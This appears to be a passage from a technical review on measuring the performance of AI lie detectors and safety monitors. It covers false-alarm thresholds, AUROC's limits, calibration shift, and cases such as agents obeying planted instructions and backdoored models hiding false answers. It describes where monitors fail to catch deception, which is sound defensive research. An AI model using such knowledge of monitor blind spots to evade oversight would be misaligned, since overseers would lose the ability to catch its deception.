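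A weaker guarantee needs less data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate within budget with high probability and thresholds that do so only on average over possible calibration sets. The average guarantee requires (false alarms + 1) / (safe examples + 1), counted on the calibration set, to be no higher than the budget. At a 5% budget, 19 safe examples with no false alarms are enough. But with the threshold at the highest of those 19 scores, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% in 0.95^19, or 38%, of calibration sets. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the monitor for months would probably want the stronger guarantee.

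### Gao's four tests

Gao's audit applies these rules to four existing tasks. None involves lying, but the monitors are probes on activations, like many lie detectors. For each task, Gao fitted the monitors on one set of data, chose thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10% on a second, with 95% confidence, and measured the results on a third. The table shows results for monitors that combine activations with features of the text.

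| Test | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | AUROC | FPR / TPR, 5% budget | FPR / TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The user's input is high-stakes | Input | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| LASR | The model will refuse a request | Request | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | An agent will obey a planted instruction | Case, with ten attempts | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20% / 58% |
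| ST-WebAgentBench | A web agent will fail its task | Task template | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had decided in advance that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% at both budgets, and none did, for different reasons. Models Under Pressure had only 69 honest calibration inputs, so the threshold for the 5% budget was set at the highest of their scores and flagged only 0.7% of honest test inputs. If honest and dishonest scores followed equally wide bell curves with the same AUROC, the true positive rate would be 48% at a 0.7% false positive rate and 78% at 5%. The monitor's true positive rate of 64% is therefore higher than expected from its AUROC, and some of the shortfall comes from having so little calibration data.

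LASR had plenty of calibration data. Gao also tried thresholds without the safety margin. The threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate caught 81% of refusals but flagged 11.4% of the other requests. The one for 5% still caught only 75% of refusals, so more calibration data would not have been enough at that rate. About a fifth of the test requests had appeared in the training data, but the results on the remaining 762 were similar.

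Monitors with similar AUROCs could differ widely in detection at a fixed budget. On Models Under Pressure, adding activations to a text-only monitor raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. On LASR, Gao trained one version to rank well only at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao calls this result exploratory, and a similar version for the 5% budget did much worse than the original.

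In the AgentDojo test, an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a tool result containing a planted instruction. The monitor uses the activations just before the agent's next step to predict whether the agent will carry out the instruction. Gao ran every case ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor's score exceeds the threshold on any safe attempt, and as a detection if it does so on any unsafe attempt. Cases with both safe and unsafe attempts count toward both rates.

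A secondary monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 when Gao compared individual attempts. At the 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and at 10% it detected four. Some of the difference arises because the AUROC compares attempts while the detection rate counts cases, but an operator who saw only the AUROC would not expect this monitor to miss all 38 cases at the 5% budget.

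Gao set a minimum of 40 positive cases before the test and labels the evidence insufficient because there were only 38. But all 38 were missed, and if the true detection rate were 7.6%, the chance of that would be (1 − 0.076)^38, or about 5%. The result therefore still rules out, with 95% confidence, a detection rate above about 8% on cases like these.

At the 10% budget, by contrast, the monitors raised too many false alarms. The main activation monitor raised them on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text-only and combined monitors on 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.2%, so the two sets almost certainly differed. For the activation monitor, lowering the threshold from the 5% setting to the 10% setting flagged three more of the 100 calibration cases but 14 more of the 75 test cases. The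 calibration scores gave little reason to expect so many safe test cases in the narrow range between the two thresholds.

The number of attempts per case also affected the false positive rate. When Gao recalibrated the combined monitor with a 10% target, the rate was 11.8% with one attempt, 10.9% with three and 10.6% with five, all much closer to the target than the 20% with ten. Gao warns against choosing the alarm unit after seeing such results. A system that retries failed tasks needs a different threshold from one that runs each task once.

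A monitor's false-alarm rate can also be much higher in one part of a test than in the test as a whole. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of all cases but on 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack.

**ST-WebAgentBench.** This test had only 23 honest calibration units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm budget, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao points out that the resulting false positive rate of zero is not a success.

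Gao concludes that none of the four tests supports using the monitor as an alarm, but does not claim that activation monitors fail in general. The tests are not a random sample of tasks, and Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing alarms or the benefit of acting on them.

### When calibration data differ from real use

The formula for m assumes that the honest outputs used in calibration come from the same distribution as those the monitor sees later. False-alarm budgets generally hold when this is true. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated and tested their single-threshold monitors on the same datasets of maths solutions and harmful conversations, and the false-alarm rates stayed within budget. The detection rate still depended on the underlying scores. It was close to 100% with a model trained to spot harmful text token by token, but below 80% on conversations scored by a general safety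 classifier.

Deployment data is rarely so similar to calibration data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, allowing a false-alarm rate of 5%. They then measured false alarms on the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. The table gives their results for a linear probe, including the share of attacks caught when they set the threshold on ToxicChat instead.

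| Model | False positive rate on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, a false positive rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance, but all four rates are higher. The probe's harmless training examples included Dolly prompts, so it may have learned to give that kind of prompt low scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because a detector without such training, which only measures how unusual the text is, also exceeded the false-positive budget on all four models.

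The finding is a concern for lie detection because Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of their two probes and their unrelated-questions classifier on replies to Alpaca, another curated collection of instructions. Detectors with a 1% false positive rate on Alpaca could have a much higher rate on conversations with real users. Their balanced accuracies don't show whether this happens, because the honest outputs in the tests were also answers to researchers' prompts.

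A longer or cleaner calibration run doesn't solve the problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares the text of agents' replies. At its threshold, the guardrail raised no alarms on 192 legitimate calibration replies from each of two models. If those replies were independent, the true false positive rate would be below 1.6% with 95% confidence, by the same argument used for the 38 missed cases. But when the request templates and source formats were new, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's.

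Recalibrating on the new data corrects only the false-alarm rate. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set the thresholds of prompt-injection detectors to give a 1% false positive rate on one source of data. With those thresholds unchanged, the detectors missed 69% to 97% of attacks from another source. One detector scored harmless documents from the new sources so high that a 1% false positive rate there required the highest possible threshold, at which it missed more than 98% of attacks.

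Even when a detector's false positive rate is measured correctly, a tiny change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks it catches. On Llama-2, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of attacks that add a specially tuned suffix to a harmful request. It caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because their scores were nearly identical. With the false positive rate capped at 1%, no detector based on a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families.

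Operators can address this by calibrating the threshold on real traffic. They don't know which outputs are honest, but this matters little if lies are rare. Suppose one output in a thousand is a lie and the threshold flags 1% of all traffic. Lies can then make up at most a tenth of the flagged outputs, so the false positive rate is between about 0.9% and 1%. This estimate fails if lies are common, and operators have to recalibrate when the traffic or the model changes.

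### Alarms before and after the failure

A monitor can stay within its allowed false-alarm rate and catch every failure, yet raise each alarm too late to prevent the failure. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. A loop has an identifiable first token, so they could check whether each alarm came before or after it. They set thresholds on validation data so that at most 5% of healthy responses triggered an alarm. The table compares linear probes on three models with a rule that flags only the last token of a response that reaches the length limit.

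| Monitor | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule, Apertus | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after the loop starts |
| Probe, Apertus | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Probe, Llama | 0.999 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Probe, Mistral | 0.992 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The length rule is useless as a warning, but its AUROC is as high as that of the best probe. Alarms at random tokens also had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90. A response's score is its highest token score, so longer responses are more likely to score high. If token scores are random and independent, a response of 4,096 tokens scores higher than one of 500 tokens with probability 4,096/4,596, or 0.89. Any lie detector that scores a run by its highest token could get a higher AUROC in the same way if deceptive runs are longer than honest ones.

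The false-alarm budget carried over well to the test data. The probes flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy test responses, and less than 1% on two sources of prompts that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training. But the timing of alarms can get worse even when the false-alarm and miss rates are both low. On those new sources, the Llama probe still caught almost every loop, but its share of early alarms fell from 59% to 20%.

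The start of a lie is harder to define, because an agent may have settled on the lie many steps before the first token of the false sentence. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) trains detectors to predict deception from the part of an agent's run before that decision. Its test set has 250 honest and 250 deceptive runs, and its main measure is AUROC. A high AUROC would show that the activations contain advance information about deception, but not how many honest runs an alarm would interrupt. A monitor that checks for early signs at every step can also raise a false alarm at every step, so its threshold has to be set using whole honest runs.

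## Other ways to report a detector's performance

Measures other than Cohen's d and AUROC describe different aspects of a detector's performance, and each has a weakness that can make a detector look better than it is.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at a stated FPR | What share of lies does the monitor catch at this rate of false alarms? | Honest test outputs resemble those in deployment | The researcher picks the FPR, or sets the threshold, after seeing the test results |
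| Partial or log-scale AUROC | How well does the detector do over a range of strict thresholds? | The range includes the threshold an operator would use | The researcher picks a flattering range |
| Likelihood ratio | How far should an alarm or a score change the odds of a lie? | Both score distributions stay the same | A handful of false alarms gives a huge, unstable ratio |
| Expected cost | Which threshold does the least harm? | Someone knows the costs and the prevalence | The researcher picks the costs afterwards |
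| Brier score, log score | How close are the detector's probabilities to the truth? | Scores are probabilities | Lies are so rare that a monitor that never suspects anything scores well |
| Calibration error | Are 30% of the outputs rated "30% likely to be a lie" really lies? | Scores are probabilities, with enough outputs at each level | The detector gives every output the same probability |

### Strict thresholds

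The case for reporting TPR at a low FPR comes partly from computer security. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that guess whether a model's training data included a particular example. They compared two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both are equally accurate, but only the first reliably violates anyone's privacy. A real attack they tested was 60% accurate on balanced data but did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

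A TPR at one strict FPR can be very uncertain, because only a few honest outputs determine the threshold. With 200 honest test outputs, a 1% FPR means two false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval for the true FPR runs from 0.12% to 3.6%. A detector with a d of 3 and equally wide bell curves would catch 49% of lies at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one. A confidence interval for the TPR that treats the threshold as exact leaves out this uncertainty, however many lies the test includes. Bootstrapping both the honest outputs and the lies, and resetting the threshold for each resample, accounts for it.

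Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis. On an ordinary plot, all FPRs below 1% share a hundredth of the width. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 1% to 10%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, summarise this part of the curve by its area. If f stands for the FPR, the area scaled to run from 0 to 1 is

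log-scale AUROC = [1 / ln(b/a)] × ∫ TPR(f) df/f, from a = 0.001 to b = 0.1.

This measure is an average TPR that gives equal weight to each tenfold range of FPR. Random guessing scores about 0.02. Cunningham and colleagues, who were detecting requests for help with biological weapons, found ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and TPR at a single FPR too noisy. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) and *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) use the same measure and range. The measure still needs plenty of data, because with 200 honest outputs, half of its value depends on the two that score highest.

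Partial AUROC keeps the ordinary axis but stops at a maximum FPR, c:

partial AUROC = (1/c) × ∫ TPR(f) df, from 0 to c.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) sets c to 5% and, like this formula, divides the area by c to get the average TPR over the range. The choice of c can matter a lot, as the two invented detectors with clustered scores show.

| | A few honest outputs outscore the lies | Half the lies look honest |
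|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Partial AUROC, FPR 0 to 10% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Partial AUROC, FPR 0 to 5% | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Log-scale AUROC, FPR 0.1% to 10% | 0.17 | 0.51 |

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject partial AUROC. They argue that nobody can justify a minimum acceptable rate without considering prevalence and the harm errors cause. This objection is good when a doctor can weigh a missed cancer against unnecessary surgery, but weaker for a monitor whose reviewers can check only a limited number of alarms. If lies are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so a limit on the FPR is roughly a limit on the reviewers' workload.

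### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is TPR/FPR. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that an output is a lie by this ratio gives the odds after an alarm. When there is no alarm, the ratio is (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). For a detector with a d of 3 and a 1% FPR, the two ratios are about 75 and 0.25. If one output in 1,000 is a lie, about one in 4,000 unflagged outputs is a lie.

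Individual scores also have likelihood ratios. The ratio at a score s is the height of the dishonest distribution at s divided by the height of the honest one. For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio rises steadily with the score. It doesn't rise steadily for the detector with a small cluster of honest outputs that outscore most lies. With that detector, a score of 4 multiplies the odds of a lie by 141, a score of 6 by 2.7, and a score of 7 by 0.37, so a response that scores 7 is more likely to be honest than one whose score is unknown.

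Carlini and colleagues base their own attack on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the best test at any fixed false positive rate flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. For the clustered detector at a 1% false positive rate, this test flags only scores between about 2.76 and 4.95. It catches 72% of lies, compared with 0.2% for a single threshold.

The improvement requires good estimates of both distributions, including the small cluster. It also means that a different kind of lie that scored 7 would now pass unflagged. A safer use of the calculation is to find out what the high-scoring honest outputs have in common and retrain the detector on more of them.

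### Expected cost

Someone who can put a cost on each kind of error can choose the threshold directly. If c_miss is the cost of a missed lie and c_false the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per output is

π × c_miss × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × c_false × FPR.

If a detector's likelihood ratio (lie to honest) rises with its score, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is the score at which the ratio equals (1 − π)c_false / (π × c_miss). Here π is the proportion of statements that are lies, c_false is the loss from a false alarm, and c_miss is the loss from a missed lie.

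The best FPR depends on the losses from false alarms and missed lies, and it need not be the customary 1%. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a lie, a false alarm has a loss of 1 unit, and a missed lie has a loss of 500. A detector with a d of 3 should flag 4.2% of honest outputs, which lets it catch 90% of lies. The expected loss per 100,000 outputs is about 9,300 units, compared with 13,500 at a 1% FPR and 50,000 without a monitor. If the loss from a missed lie is only 50 units, the best FPR falls to 0.6%, and the detector catches 69% of lies.

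Gao expresses the same idea as a benefit for detections, minus a penalty for false alarms and the cost of running the monitor. The running cost matters when one detector is a probe and the other is a large language model.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's researchers tested detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks and used a weighted error to choose thresholds. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. They chose each threshold on validation data and applied it unchanged to different test data.

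A detector can have a low weighted error even if it fails almost completely on one kind of input. One simple probe missed 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts and still had a weighted test error of 6.2%. Another missed none of these attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, and its weighted error was 21.9%. The paper also reports the separate error rates, so readers can apply their own weights.

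Van Calster and colleagues recommend a related measure, net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of cases, and p is the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a p of 10%, doctors accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. The model's AUROC was 0.91, and it flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.443. Giving everyone the advanced operation would score 0.428. The model's advantage is therefore worth about 14 extra true positives per 1,000 patients, which the AUROC alone wouldn't suggest.

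### When scores are probabilities

A detector may return a probability, such as "80% likely to be a lie". Write p for this probability, and let y be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest output. Three common measures then check the probabilities themselves:

- Brier score = average of (p − y)²
- Log score = −average of [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]
- Expected calibration error = Σ (n_k/N) × |average p in bin k − share of lies in bin k|

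For the third, researchers sort outputs into bins by p, and n_k is the number in bin k. Lower is better for all three.

The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Giving a probability of 0.1% to an output that turns out to be a lie adds 0.998 to the Brier total, where the maximum per output is 1, and 6.9 to the log total, where there is no maximum. Van Calster and colleagues call both measures strictly proper, because in expectation only the true probabilities give the best score. Calibration error is not strictly proper. A detector that gave every output a probability equal to the prevalence of lies would have a calibration error of about zero, even though it would detect nothing.

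If a fraction π of outputs are lies, a detector that gives every output the same probability π of being a lie has a Brier score of π(1 − π). This is 0.25 on balanced data but only about 0.001 when one output in 1,000 is a lie, so a low Brier score doesn't show that a detector can tell lies from other outputs. The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the detector's Brier score divided by π(1 − π). It is 0 for the constant detector and 1 for a perfect one.

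Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged but ruin their calibration. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) provide a real example in *Confidence Without Cause*, although their detectors predict something other than lying. They gave a language model versions of physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. The detectors predicted whether the detail would substantially lower the model's probability for the correct answer, which happened in 70 of 135 sets of problems.

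| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error | Missed at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine features of the prompt and output | 0.705 | 0.229 | 0.106 | 86% |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 64% |
| Activation probe | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 71% |
| Nine features plus activations | 0.772 | 0.224 | 0.171 | 71% |

The predictor with the best AUROC has the worst calibration error, and a different predictor has the best Brier score. At a 10% false positive rate, the best choice is next-token uncertainty, which has only the third-best AUROC.

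Some of these differences are too small to trust. The gap between 64% and 71% amounts to five sets of problems. With 135 cases in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have a calibration error of roughly 0.1 by chance, so only the error of 0.171 looks like real miscalibration.

Miscalibration is usually easier to repair than poor ranking. Van Calster and colleagues fit a logistic regression with the old score as its only input, which corrects the probabilities and keeps the outputs in the same order. The new probabilities are valid only where lies are as common as in the data used to fit the regression. If a detector calibrated on equal numbers of lies and honest outputs gives an output a 90% probability of being a lie, the odds are 9 to 1. Where one output in 1,000 is a lie, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

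### Gain over a cheaper monitor

None of these measures shows whether a probe is worth installing, because a monitor that only reads the text might do as well. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compare a monitor that reads only the text with one that also sees the deception probe's score for each token. They measure the probe's value by how much better the second monitor performs, and they found gains they call weak but encouraging.

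This is a fairer test than the probe's AUROC alone, but the result depends on how good the text-only monitor is. Any probe looks valuable when the monitor is weak, and there is little room for improvement when it is nearly perfect. Mishra and colleagues' probe had an AUROC 0.11 higher than a classifier that used the words of the prompt, but only 0.033 higher than next-token uncertainty, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. They recommend comparing a probe with the best low-compute alternative, trained on the same labels and scored on the same resampled examples.

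An alternative way to detect lies, which takes little compute, is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, low reported belief had an AUROC of up to 0.99 for instructed deception and 0.89 for uninstructed deception. The method failed on some models trained to answer falsely whenever a hidden trigger appeared, because those models reported high belief in their false answers. A probe that caught these cases would be useful even if it didn't improve detection in others.

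Some alternatives to a detector, such as a model's own refusals, have only one operating point. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors for harmful requests with the model's refusals. It sets each monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compares the shares of harmful prompts that the monitor and the refusals caught. The paper reports that the monitors did no better than the refusals.

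A gain from activations shows what practical text monitors miss, but it doesn't prove that activations contain information missing from the text. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so a text classifier with unlimited data and computing power could match any probe if given the same input.

### The case for threshold-free measures

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, defend AUROC for a purpose other than monitoring. They compared layers, types of probe and kinds of lie to learn how well a model's activations separate truth from deception. That question involves no operator or budget, so any threshold would be arbitrary. They acknowledge that deployed detectors need strict limits on false positives and leave that to later work.

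Their results show the problem with an arbitrary threshold. On multiple-choice questions that the model answered under harmful instructions, two probes at the same layer had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.62. With the default threshold of 0.5, the first caught 96% of lies and the second none. Even the 96% is unimpressive, because if the scores formed two equally wide bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.64 would have to flag 89% of honest answers to catch that many lies.

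The AUROC of one probe is an imperfect guide to what the activations contain. When models falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, the logistic-regression probe had an AUROC of about 0.14. A probe trained on half of those examples, using activations after a follow-up question, reached about 0.95 on the other half. The activations did distinguish the two classes, and the first probe scored low because its direction didn't transfer.

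*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) computes AUROC within each conversation and averages the results. This amounts to allowing a different threshold for each conversation, just as Glover's comparisons within scenarios allow a different threshold for each scenario.

Model updates provide the strongest evidence that operators need more than AUROC. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then updated the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons.

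A check based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the false positive rate from the mean and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts flagged 92% of them, and correctly passed 90% of the other cases. Resetting the threshold using those prompts corrected the false positive rate without new labels. The stored prompts need to be kept free of harmful ones, because when high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the set, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

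Van Calster and colleagues consider AUROC a sound measure of ranking, but say that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful. They recommend reporting AUROC with a calibration plot, a measure of utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores in each class.

### A model report

As an example of a full report, suppose the developers of the detector with the small high-scoring cluster of honest outputs test it on 2,000 honest and 2,000 dishonest responses. The report starts with the histograms, given here as the share of each class in each score range.

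| Score | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| 0 to 1 | 32.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 2 | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| 2 to 3 | 2.0% | 13.6% |
| 3 to 4 | 0.2% | 34.1% |
| 4 to 5 | 0.7% | 34.1% |
| 5 to 6 | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| 6 to 7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Above 7 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The honest column falls to 0.2% and then rises again, which is the second hump that warns against a strict threshold.

| Line of the report | Value | What it adds |
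|---|---|---|
| Counts per class | 2,000 honest, 2,000 dishonest | Lets readers work out how uncertain the other figures are |
| Alarm unit | One response | Fixes what a "1% false positive rate" is 1% of |
| Source of the threshold | 2,000 other honest responses of the same kinds, from the same version of the model | Shows that nobody tuned the threshold on the test data, and when to set it again |
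| d | 2.7 (difference in means, divided by the square root of the average of the two variances) | Gives the average separation in a form that doesn't depend on the class mix |
| AUROC | 0.95 | Shows how well the detector ranks outputs, whatever the scale of its scores |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 99% | Shows that a lenient threshold works |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 71% (13% to 95%) | Shows that performance here depends on luck in setting the threshold |
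| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.2% (0.1% to 0.5%) | Shows that a strict threshold is useless |
| Precision if one response in 1,000 is a lie | 1.0%, 1.4% and 0.02% at the three FPRs | Tells reviewers how many of their alarms will be real |

The ranges in brackets cover only the uncertainty from setting the threshold on 2,000 responses. When the threshold is set for a 5% false positive rate, the true rate could easily be 4%, where the detector catches 12% of lies, or 6%, where it catches 95%.

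A real report should also include the best text-only monitor's results on the same responses and, if the scores are probabilities, a calibration plot.

With this report, an operator can see that the detector shouldn't raise alarms by itself but could screen responses for a slower, more accurate monitor. At the 10% setting, it would send the monitor about 10,100 of every 100,000 responses, including 99 of the 100 lies.
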